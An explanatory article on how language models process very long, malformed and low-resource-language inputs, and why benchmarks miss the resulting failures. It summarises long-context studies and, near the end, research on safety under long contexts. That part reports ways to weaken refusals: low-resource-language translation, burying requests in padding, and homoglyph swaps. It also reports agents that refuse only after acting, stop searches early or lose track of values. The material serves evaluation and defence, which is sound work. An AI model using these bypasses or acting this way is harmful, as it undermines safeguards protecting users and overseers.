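# How language models handle very long, malformed and low-resource-language inputs, and why evaluations miss the failures

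## What are edge-case inputs, and how does a model read them?

An edge-case input is text that is much longer or more damaged than most of what a language model was trained and tested on, or that is in a language its training and testing covered less. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more text one small piece at a time. Most of their training text is fairly short, fairly clean, and in English or one of a few other widely written languages, but people send them more varied text.

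Edge-case inputs include text that is very long, malformed or in a low-resource language. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes a conversation of more than a million words that Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, had with the chatbot over 300 hours. A clerk might paste in a malformed insurance form from an old database, with the claimant's name, Muñoz, garbled as MuÃ±oz and half the field labels missing. A mother in Ibadan might ask about her child's fever in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers but a tiny share of the text on the web. All three texts go through the same steps inside a model, but the problems arise at different steps for each.

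### From text to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model receives these numbers instead of letters or words. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives two reasons for using pieces of words. The first is that Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so it is unclear what would count as a word. The second is that new words keep appearing as a text gets longer, so no finite word list can cover them all. The number of different words |V| in a text of N running words follows |V| = kN^β, where k is a constant and β is often about 0.5, which means that a text four times as long has about twice as many different words.

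Developers build the vocabulary by counting how often symbols occur together in a sample of text. In byte-pair encoding, a standard method, a program starts from single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into one symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. One tokenizer may keep "dogs" whole while another cuts it into "dog" and "s". *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the typo "teh", which is more likely to have its own token in a tokenizer built on raw web text, where people often make that slip, than in one built on carefully edited text.

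Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, covers more than 150,000 characters in 168 scripts, so most of them are rare in any sample. Some tokenizers therefore include the 256 possible bytes as tokens, so that they can represent any character, if necessary as a short sequence of bytes. This is called byte fallback. Tokenizers without it can lose text. For example, the tokenizer for T5, a Google model from 2020, cannot represent curly braces, which makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages.

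Software misread the bytes in the clerk's form before the text reached a tokenizer. UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode, writes ñ as two bytes, and software that assumes an older Western European encoding displays them as the two characters Ã and ±. Programmers call such text mojibake. The Yoruba question has a different problem, because Yoruba uses dots under letters and tone marks to distinguish words. For example, ọkọ is a husband, ọkọ́ a hoe and ọkọ̀ a vehicle. On a keyboard without the marks, all three become "oko". Even a correctly typed Yoruba sentence usually takes more tokens than its English translation.

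### From tokens to a reply

Each token number selects a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. The central operation in each of its layers is attention, which brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of a later one. In "By the pond, she sat down on the bank", attention can add information from "pond" to the vector for "bank", moving it toward the meaning "waterside" and away from "financial institution".

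The arithmetic is short. For the token at position i the layer computes a query vector qᵢ, and for every position j up to and including i it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The weight of token j for token i is

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all positions m up to i. The layer multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to update the vector at position i. The weights for any one position sum to 1. In a context of a million tokens, a single relevant sentence competes for its share with everything else in there.

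Attention by itself is "order-agnostic", as a Manning textbook chapter puts it, so developers have to supply the order of the tokens separately. A simple method is to learn a vector for each position, up to some maximum, and add it to the token's own vector. Many newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. With either method, how a model behaves at a given distance depends on the sequence lengths it was trained on. Altıntaş and colleagues trained their models on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so that training didn't directly shape how the models behave at position 800,000.

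After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Heintz (2026), in *LLM LE2 VT2026 Basics*, illustrates this with the phrase "and thanks for all the", where "fish" gets a probability of 0.70, "memories" 0.10 and "support" 0.05. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this loop until the reply is complete. The loop has no built-in step for rejecting unreadable text, so a mangled input yields probabilities just as a clean one does, and the model will write a fluent continuation of either.

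### The context window and the chat template

The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next token, and the context window is the context's maximum size. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory", as distinct from the much larger body of text used in training. The model's reply also counts toward the window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input can fill at most 922,000 and the output 128,000.

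The number of words in a million tokens depends on the tokenizer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives roughly 555,000 words for the company's current tokenizer and about 750,000 for its earlier ones. At the current rate, a million-word conversation would be about 1.8 million tokens, too many for either company's window.

In a chat, the software normally resends the whole earlier conversation to the model with every new message, so the context grows turn by turn. What happens at the limit depends on the product. When developers call Anthropic's newer models directly, the models stop generating once they reach it. Chat applications can drop the oldest text first, or replace the early turns with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. Three weeks into a conversation, the model may therefore receive only the last part of it. The limit can also differ between products. Anthropic's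 *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of a million tokens for developers, while Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives 500,000 for the same model in a chat.

A model that only continues text also needs a way to tell whose turn it is. The chat template provides this by turning a conversation into one sequence of tokens in a fixed format, with special marker tokens around each message. The markers show whether the message comes from the user, the assistant (the model) or the system (the operator's standing instructions). The user never sees these markers, but an input is malformed if they are wrong or missing. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts many openly available models, describes two models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, that use different markers, and warns that the wrong ones make performance "drastically worse". If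 the marker that opens the assistant's reply is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

### Safety training and guard classifiers

Developers first pre-train a chat model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues any text in a plausible way. Further training on conversations makes it answer as an assistant. Part of this further training, called safety training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers do this with example conversations, or by rewarding good replies and penalising bad ones. Both methods adjust the same next-token probabilities that pre-training did. After a request for help with a poisoning, for example, the opening words of a refusal become likely and those of a recipe unlikely. A refusal is thus a learned continuation of a certain kind of text, so how reliably the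 model refuses depends on whether the new input resembles the text it learned from.

Many products add a second barrier, the guard classifier, which is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the classifiers on the company's recent models can decline a request before the model writes anything or stop an answer partway through, and legitimate work in cybersecurity or biology can also trigger them. These classifiers are separate from the model they screen, and Anthropic offers a limited group of customers Claude Mythos 5, which has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5 but lacks the classifiers.

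It can be hard to tell from outside which barrier acted. Anthropic returns the same stop signal whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself declined, and developers must check another field to tell which. Sometimes no refusal appears at all because, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains, many flagged questions go to a less capable model, which answers instead. A test of the finished product may therefore reveal little about the model inside it. A guard classifier also has its own training data, and its gaps may not match those of the model it protects.

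### Why common inputs teach so little about rare ones

A model's training distribution is the kinds of text it learned from and how much of each there was. Large companies rarely publish theirs in detail, but Altıntaş and colleagues did for their small research models. Of about 100 billion training tokens, 40 billion were English and 15 billion each were Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, with none allotted to Yoruba.

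Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training data. A kind of text that makes up a hundredth of a percent of that data has about that much influence on the adjustments, and a kind that is absent has none. Much of what a model learns still carries over to such text, but training doesn't guarantee this. Each behaviour can also carry over to a different extent, because the stages of training use different data. For example, a model may learn a fair amount of a language in pre-training but see almost no examples of it in safety training. It could then understand a harmful request in that language well enough to answer, but not reliably refuse it.

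Measured against the training distribution, edge-case inputs come in three kinds.

Very long inputs are far longer than most of the texts a model is trained and tested on. There is no fixed threshold, because lengths that were extreme for models in 2020 are routine for models in 2026.

Malformed inputs have typos, broken markup, the wrong encoding or missing parts, or contain no intelligible request. *Malformed Inputs*, a test by LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI evaluations, includes blank messages, text cut off mid-sentence, questions full of invisible characters, requests buried in pasted code, and random keystrokes.

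Out-of-language inputs are written in a low-resource language, or in a form of a language that is scarce in the training data. A language's resource level is the amount of text available in it for training, regardless of how many people speak it. Researchers usually estimate it from proxies such as the language's share of crawled web pages. The category includes mixed-language, romanised and dialect text. Nothing in such text is broken, although LatticeFlow AI classes language mixing and romanised text as malformed input. Pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese, is part of everyday communication but rare in training data, according to Altıntaş and colleagues. An Egyptian who texts in Egyptian Arabic is also writing normally, but Arabic has much less informal dialect text than formal text.

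The kinds overlap. A Yoruba question without its tone marks, at the end of a very long chat, is all three.

### Accidents, attacks and what can go wrong

Most edge-case inputs are accidental. People hit enter too early, paste in far more than they meant to, or write the way they talk at home. Others are deliberate. *Input threats*, from the software-security non-profit OWASP, covers cases in which an attacker crafts inputs to a deployed system "to achieve malicious goals". An attacker might translate a harmful request into a low-resource language, bury it in a huge document, or swap a Latin "a" for the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. An honest user can trigger the same weakness by writing in their own language or copying from a badly encoded file, and the model gets the same tokens in either case. But an attacker can try a hundred variants and needs only one to work, while an ordinary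 user mostly sends one version and gets the typical result. A failure rate from an attack study is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary users see failures, and a rate measured on everyday text can badly understate what an attacker could achieve.

Wrong answers, harmful answers and needless refusals also need separate counts. A wrong answer is false or misses the request, even if it confidently answers a different question. A harmful answer gives help that the model should have declined to provide. The share of harmful requests that get such an answer is the unsafe-response rate, which many papers call the jailbreak or attack success rate. A needless refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. The refusal rate on harmless requests measures these, and it needs reporting separately from the refusal rate on harmful ones. A model that refused every request would have an unsafe-response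 rate of zero but would be useless. Similarly, a low unsafe-response rate in Yoruba could mean that the model is good at refusing harmful requests, or that its Yoruba is too poor to help with any request.

Developers and researchers measure this with evaluation sets, which are fixed collections of test inputs with a rule for scoring the replies. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields. Hardly anyone needs answers to those particular questions, so the score is useful as an estimate of how the model would do on similar ones, much as a poll of a thousand voters is used to estimate what the rest think. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test inputs resemble the ones people will send. LatticeFlow AI claims that malformed input is constant in real use and that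 capability benchmarks almost never cover it. The company sells a test, so its claim needs checking against the benchmarks.

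## How well do models use very long inputs?

A model with a million-token window can accept a very long text without making good use of it. One way to check is to ask the same question twice, once with the whole text in the context and once with only the relevant passages. In most published tests, the model answers worse with the whole text, a decline that researchers call context rot. The size of the decline depends heavily on the task and the age of the model.

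### Early tests

The best-known test of long inputs is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long document about other things and asks a question that only the needle answers. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues studied whether the position of the answer matters. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), they placed the document containing the answer at different points among documents that lacked it. In a second task, models had to look up one entry in a long JSON file, a list of labelled values. Accuracy was highest when the answer was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle.

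This pattern hasn't held up as a general rule. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens, with needles at six depths. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and on long inputs they often did better with a needle in the middle than with one at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, found no notable difference between the 11 positions in its needle task.

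Hsieh and colleagues built the RULER benchmark in 2024 to test more than whether a model can find one sentence in a long input. Some tasks require tracking variables through the text, and others require answering a question using one or more of the many documents provided. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on two of RULER's question sets. As the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the model's score fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on the easier set and from 71.2% to 63.2% on the harder one.

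A needle is easy to find when it repeats the words of the question. NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025) uses needles that don't. For example, one question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Scores on NoLiMa drop significantly as the input grows. Chroma objects that 72.4% of the question-needle pairs require a fact from outside the text, such as that the Kiasma is in Helsinki, so the test measures general knowledge as well as reading. This is a fair criticism of what NoLiMa measures, but missing knowledge alone can't explain the drop, because a model that didn't know where the museum was would fail on short inputs too.

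### The same task with more text around it

Longer inputs often come with harder tasks, so a lower score may have little to do with length. Summarising ten reports, for example, is harder than summarising one. To isolate the effect of length, Chroma kept the question and the "needle" (the passage containing the answer) fixed and changed only the amount of irrelevant text around them. It made 194,480 calls to models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all current in mid-2025.

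For one of its questions, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", Chroma wrote eight needles, which are sentences containing the answer. Some were worded much like the question, and others much less so. On short inputs, the better models found even the needles that were least like the question. Scores fell as the input grew, and they fell faster for needles that resembled the question less.

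Chroma then added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question, such as one about the best tip from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew as inputs got longer. The Claude models often responded that they could find no answer, while the GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the haystack into random order. This is surprising because a needle might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay, and Chroma doesn't explain the result.

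The most realistic part of the study used LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past chats. Chroma gave each model 306 questions, once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did clearly better on the short version. Letting a model reason before answering raised both scores but didn't close the gap. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. It replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, although it did.

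Every model Chroma tested lost accuracy on longer text, even when the task was only to copy it. Chroma asked models to reproduce up to 10,000 repetitions of a word with one different word among them, such as a single "apples" in a long run of "apple". Some models drifted into unrelated text. One output from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, switched from repeating "golden" to text about needing to "chill out". The output in this task grows along with the input, so the task tests long writing as well as long reading.

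Chroma builds retrieval software, which selects passages for a model to read, so the results suit its business. It has published the code needed to reproduce the results.

These tests don't show whether a model fails to find the right passage or finds it but fails to use it. Du and colleagues designed their study to separate the two failures. They took problems from standard short tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval), and added their own task of summing three of fifty listed numbers. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and put essays between them as filler. In a separate run, they had the model recite the evidence and the question, and counted the recital as correct only if every token matched.

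When its input was padded with filler to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, so it could evidently still read them. But its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%, even though the input was well within its 128,000-token window.

The larger commercial models of the time held up much better. With 30,000 blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the school mathematics and nothing on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. The finding that length alone hurts performance is therefore strong for small open models but fairly weak for the larger commercial ones, at least at these lengths.

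### Why does more text make answers worse?

One proposed cause is attention dilution, in which each added token takes a little attention weight from the others because the weights sum to 1. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind gave this explanation in May 2025, according to The Decoder.

An idealised example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that one relevant token has an attention score 8 higher than each of n other tokens, which all score the same. The formula for attention weights then gives it

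weight = e^8 ÷ (e^8 + n)

where e^8 is about 2,981. With 1,000 other tokens, the relevant one gets about 75% of the weight. With 10,000 it gets 23%, and with 100,000 only 3%, so that nearly everything the layer passes on comes from irrelevant text.

The example describes a single attention head, one of many that run in parallel in each layer, and does not predict a real model's accuracy. Real scores vary widely from token to token, and other heads may pick up what one head misses. Dilution does make long inputs harder to use, but the arithmetic doesn't rule out using them well, because training can widen the score gap between relevant and irrelevant tokens. Each tenfold increase in n requires an extra ln 10, or about 2.3 points, of score advantage, so an advantage of 12.6 instead of 8 would restore the 75% at 100,000 tokens.

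By the same formula, a distractor token that also has an advantage of 8 takes as much weight as 2,981 neutral ones. Adding one distractor to the case with 1,000 other tokens cuts the relevant token's share from 75% to 43%. This may be why a single sentence about a professor's writing tip can do more harm than pages of unrelated essays. Longer real documents also tend to contain more near-matches, such as earlier drafts of a clause or last year's figure for the same item.

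Another cause is that training data contains few long texts, and even in those the next word rarely depends on a detail far back. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested this idea by training Mistral-7B, a small open model, on generated questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each answer depended on one or more passages of about 128 tokens, which could be anywhere in the text. After this training, the model largely overcame its weakness at using information in the middle of the context, so at least that weakness came more from the data than from the architecture.

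Two further experiments by Du and colleagues help separate these causes. In one, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. This rules out dilution and distraction, leaving only the greater distance between evidence and question. With 30,000 masked tokens in between, Llama's accuracy on the sums still fell from 97% to 47%, and a Mistral model's fell from 66% to 32%. Du and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward positions that were common in training.

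In the other experiment, they put blank spaces before the evidence, which kept it right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Dilution could explain this drop, but the distance between the evidence and the question can't. Both probably lower accuracy, and neither is likely to account for the whole decline.

The last proposed cause is a build-up of errors in the model's own earlier output. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrects its errors, it will complete a 100-step job correctly only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Real models catch some of their mistakes, so this estimate is pessimistic. *COMPASS*, by Wan, Ling and colleagues, describes the same compounding in models that work through long tasks, and adds that a long history also makes them overlook critical evidence. In one run from another study, a model correctly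 read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. After that, the context contained both figures, and nothing marked the second as a mistake.

### When the context fills up with the model's own work

That run comes from *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), a test of agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine or a spreadsheet and reading what they return. Its context starts short and grows with each call.

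LOCA-bench has 15 office-style tasks. In one, the agent must collect the dates of final exams from a course website and emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while a program adds courses, announcements and emails to increase the amount the agent needs to read, from 8,000 tokens up to 256,000. A script compares the finished spreadsheet with the correct one and marks the run as a pass or a fail. Each model did 75 runs at each length. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for four of the seven models.

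| Model | 8K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Some of this decline occurred because the models couldn't see all the text at once. Claude Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens, but its runs at the 128K level used 433,000 on average, so the software had to cut off early material. DeepSeek-V3.2's window was only 130,000. But Gemini 3 Flash's success rate also fell by more than two thirds, even though it accepts more than a million tokens. Workload probably explains another part of the decline, since more courses mean more exams to enter, and a single mistake fails the run under all-or-nothing scoring. LOCA-bench shows convincingly that agents of that generation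 failed at larger versions of a job they could do, but not how much of the failure was due to length itself.

The recorded runs show how the agents failed. One agent had to find all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Another was told to keep a file's column names but changed them without opening the file. Most models made more tool calls as the material grew to about 96,000 tokens. Beyond that, the number of calls levelled off, so the models read a shrinking share of the material.

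Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found similar early stopping in web research. They tested four open models with context windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on three question sets, including BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. They sorted the runs by how they ended: the model gave up, answered while admitting doubt, answered confidently, or reached a limit with no answer. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.7 gave up or gave a wrong answer while admitting doubt in 58.2% of runs, and Qwen3.5 did so in 53.4%. Neither model ran out of context or turns in any of these runs, and they averaged fewer than 30 tool calls.

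Hard questions lead to long searches, so Xia and colleagues ran every question five times to check whether difficulty alone explained why the long searches failed. Even when a model failed on a question it usually got right, it had often given up or answered in doubt. Among runs of similar length, those with more fruitless steps were more likely to end this way, which suggests that a record of failed attempts makes a model more likely to give up at the next step. Prompting GLM-4.7 to keep searching, up to twice per run, only reduced the rate of such endings from 58.2% to 57.8%.

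Other agents search for too long. Liu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, compared six agents and found that they often found useful evidence early, then kept searching with little benefit. Accuracy depended more on how much of the relevant evidence an agent had found than on how many searches it ran. In both studies, the models were poor at judging whether they had enough evidence, which could lead them to stop too early or too late.

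### Giving the model less to read

If long contexts cause trouble, developers can keep them short, which they call context management. Du and colleagues tried the simplest version, in which the model copies out the relevant passages and then answers in a fresh context that contains only those passages and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method only works if the model can find the relevant passages in the long input.

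Agents need a way to manage their context throughout a task. Xia and colleagues compared seven methods, including one in which the model replaced its history with a summary whenever the context reached 32,000 tokens. With this method, GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 33.8% to 49.0%, and the share of runs in which the model gave up or gave a doubtful wrong answer fell from 58.2% to 1.4%. However, tool calls more than doubled, and 41.6% of runs now ended with no answer. Part of the gain must come from the extra searching that a shorter context allows, which is also how Xia and colleagues interpret it. *Lost in the Maze* reports that better results needn't require more tool calls. Its search system, SLIM, scored 56% on BrowseComp with OpenAI's o3 model, 8 points above the other open systems, with four to six times fewer calls.

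No single method suits every model. Qwen3.5 did best on BrowseComp when it handed subtasks to helper agents that returned only their conclusions, which raised its accuracy from 35.0% to 54.0%. For GLM-4.7, the same method was the weakest of the seven on average across the three question sets, though still better than using no method. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* tested the simpler method of hiding old search results, in models from 4 billion to 284 billion parameters. The benefit rose and then fell asymmetrically as the models' unaided accuracy increased, so a method that works on one model may do little for a stronger or weaker one.

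In LOCA-bench, the most reliable method was to let the model write a small program that calls the tools and returns only the final result. This kept hundreds of product listings out of the context, and a program can go through every page of a catalogue instead of stopping at the first. At the 128K level, the method raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3%, and it helped all four models Zeng and colleagues tested it on. Summarising the history slightly lowered GPT-5.2's score. Running Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's agent software lowered its score from 34.0% to 26.7%, because the model launched helper agents without giving them the tools they needed.

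Summaries also have weaknesses unrelated to length. Yao, Huang and colleagues note in *ARC* that an early error or misplaced emphasis can survive in a summary that nobody revisits. A summary can also leave out the one detail that matters later. OpenAI gives this risk as a reason for a new feature in Codex, its coding agent, that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across several context windows and search the earlier ones, for example to find out why a previous fix failed.

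### What can the newest models do with a million tokens?

The developers' own results for 2026 are far better than anything in the studies above. OpenAI uses a test called MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". The harder version has eight such requests. On that version, GPT-6 Astra scores 100.0% for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for inputs of 512,000 to a million. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it, scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

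OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 36.6% and 74.0% in the longest range, according to figures CodingFleet credits to OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.3%. OpenAI's best score rose by about 60 points within a few model releases, so a conclusion about MRCR from early 2026 would already be badly out of date.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, said that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" with GPT-6 Astra. He appears to be right about telling similar passages apart. But that task requires the model to do very little with a passage once it has found it, and Opper's page on the model lists a score of only 81% for long-context reasoning.

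GraphWalks requires more work from the model. The context contains a long list of one-way links between nodes with meaningless names. In the easier task, the model must name every node that links directly to a given node. In the harder task, breadth-first search, it must follow links outward from a starting node and name every node a certain number of steps away, so missing one node early on can make it miss all the nodes beyond it. Answers are scored by F1, which penalises both missing and wrong nodes.

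Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 91.1% on breadth-first search at 256,000 tokens and 79.4% at a million. On the easier task, it scored 99.96% and 97.5% at those lengths. Chroma points out that a bigger graph also means more links to follow, so the 12-point drop on breadth-first search can't be attributed to length alone. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 68.1% on breadth-first search at a million tokens. Anthropic lists GPT-5.5 at 45.4%, but that figure is OpenAI's own, and Anthropic has changed both the prompt and the scoring rule, so the two companies' results aren't strictly comparable.

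Both companies have since released newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so even these scores are a little behind the frontier.

For the best models of 2026, finding a particular passage in a long text is largely solved, even among near-copies and at close to a million tokens. So is collecting items that a model can recognise one at a time. Models have improved quickly at reasoning where each step depends on the one before and the evidence is spread throughout the input, but this isn't solved.

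Performance on long agent tasks is harder to judge. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LoHoSearch* that the strongest models now exceed 90% on BrowseComp, the question set on which GLM-4.7 often gave up. But much of that success comes from avoiding long contexts. Anthropic had Mythos 5 summarise its history at 200,000 tokens, a fifth of its context window, and its best score, 93.3%, came from several agents with separate contexts. The LOCA-bench results are for models from 2025, and current models would probably do better. Until someone shows that they do, users have good reason to split up very long jobs and to check that the model read to the end.

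## Do safety behaviours hold in very long contexts?

In a long text, a model may overlook a fact and give a wrong answer, or overlook that a request is harmful and help with something it would have declined in a short chat. It could also decline more and more requests as the context grows, including harmless ones. In tests of models from 2025, refusal rates rose in some cases and fell in others.

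Length is only one possible cause of a safety failure in a long context. A long context also tends to contain more material on the subject of the request, including the model's own earlier replies, which can make similar replies more likely. The user may also have repeated the request many times. Experimenters can isolate the effect of length by adding text unrelated to the request, and the effect of content by comparing relevant and irrelevant text of the same length. The effect of repeated requests is harder to isolate because each one adds both length and content.

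### Padding harmful tasks with other text

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) measured how context length affects agents. It used AgentHarm, a public test with 44 tasks in eight categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, along with harmless tasks for comparison. The agent's tools, such as a search engine and a function for posting on social media, are simulated, so it sends no real posts or emails. A program scores how much of each task the agent completed, from 0 to 1, and a second language model judges whether the agent refused.

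Every task comes in four versions. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest, which spells out the steps and names the first tool to call, so that failures would more likely come from the added text than from a lack of skill. They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, which was random tokens, fiction, articles related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks that the model had to ignore. They put the padding before the task, where an agent's past work would be, or after it, as when a user adds material below a request.

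The table shows what happened when they put random tokens after the task.

| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M tokens | rose from about 5% to about 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | fell by 10 points |
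| GPT-5 | 400K | stayed very high | stable up to 10K, the longest padding tried |

The table gives two figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens because the paper is inconsistent. Hadeliya and colleagues report about 10% in the abstract, but in the results they say the rate fell to half its starting value, which would be about 40%. Either figure would be a large drop.

When a model stops refusing harmful tasks, the danger depends on whether it can still carry them out. Grok 4 Fast's scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and by 200,000 it couldn't do even the harmless ones. An agent that agrees to commit fraud but can't operate its tools does little damage. The greater danger would be at context lengths where refusals have weakened but skills haven't. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to this, refusing slightly less often and completing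 slightly more of the harmful tasks as its context grew to 50,000 tokens.

Results with other kinds of padding suggest that random tokens overstate the problem. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks with fiction or related articles as padding than with random tokens, and the fewest with other tasks as padding. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also did better when the padding came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that this is because the instructions are then close to where the model starts work. An agent's history normally comes before the latest request, so real agents may do better than the table implies. The study didn't test padding made of code or tool output, which fills much of a real agent's context, and it left out the Claude models because of budget limits.

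### Why a refusal may not mean that a model is being careful

GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose about eightfold, which would look like a great improvement on a safety benchmark. But its score on harmless tasks halved over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the refusals. The model may have lost track of the task. A model is likely to apologise and say it can't help when a request is plainly harmful, but also when it can't tell what the request is. Its refusal rate was also lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, even though its skills were worse still, which doesn't suggest that it was growing steadily more cautious.

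Checking how often the model refuses harmless tasks at the same length helps to tell the two explanations apart. If these refusals rise as fast as refusals of harmful tasks, the model is probably confused. If only refusals of harmful tasks rise, the model is still distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones.

The number of refusals counted also depends on which model judges the replies. For three of the four models, Hadeliya and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano itself as the judge, after checking on a sample that its decisions nearly always matched those of the larger GPT-4o. But GPT-5 often offers a harmless alternative instead of declining outright, and GPT-4.1-nano didn't count these replies as refusals. For GPT-5, they therefore used GPT-4o and explicitly told it to count such replies.

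An agent may also refuse too late. It might search for the information it needs to run a disinformation campaign and refuse only when it is time to post. The judge records a refusal, but the agent has already done the search, and with real tools it could have sent emails or copied private data by then. Late refusals were a small share of the total in this study, but their share grew with longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Someone who reads only the final message would not see that the refusal came late, so evaluators also need to check the tool calls.

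### When the document is about the harmful subject

Text on the same subject as a harmful request can weaken refusals at much shorter lengths. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 documents averaging 5,424 words. Annotators collected web pages on subjects such as drug trafficking, hate speech and self-harm, and for each document wrote three instructions that might draw an unsafe answer. Lu and colleagues kept the instruction most likely to do so and compared each model's replies to it with and without the document.

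Every model was less safe with the document. GPT-4o's share of safe results fell from 73.7% to 40.4%, Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 89.9% to 77.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 74.2% to 13.4%. Only the two Claude models tested scored above 55% with the document.

The scoring exaggerates these drops. Lu and colleagues ran each document twice, with the instruction once at the start and once at the end, and counted the result as safe only if both replies were safe. Without the document, a model had to pass only once. If the two replies failed independently, a model that was safe 89.9% of the time would pass both runs 80.8% of the time (0.899²), so most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop could come from this rule. The rule can't explain Llama's result, because the same calculation gives 55.1%, far above Llama's actual score of 13.4%.

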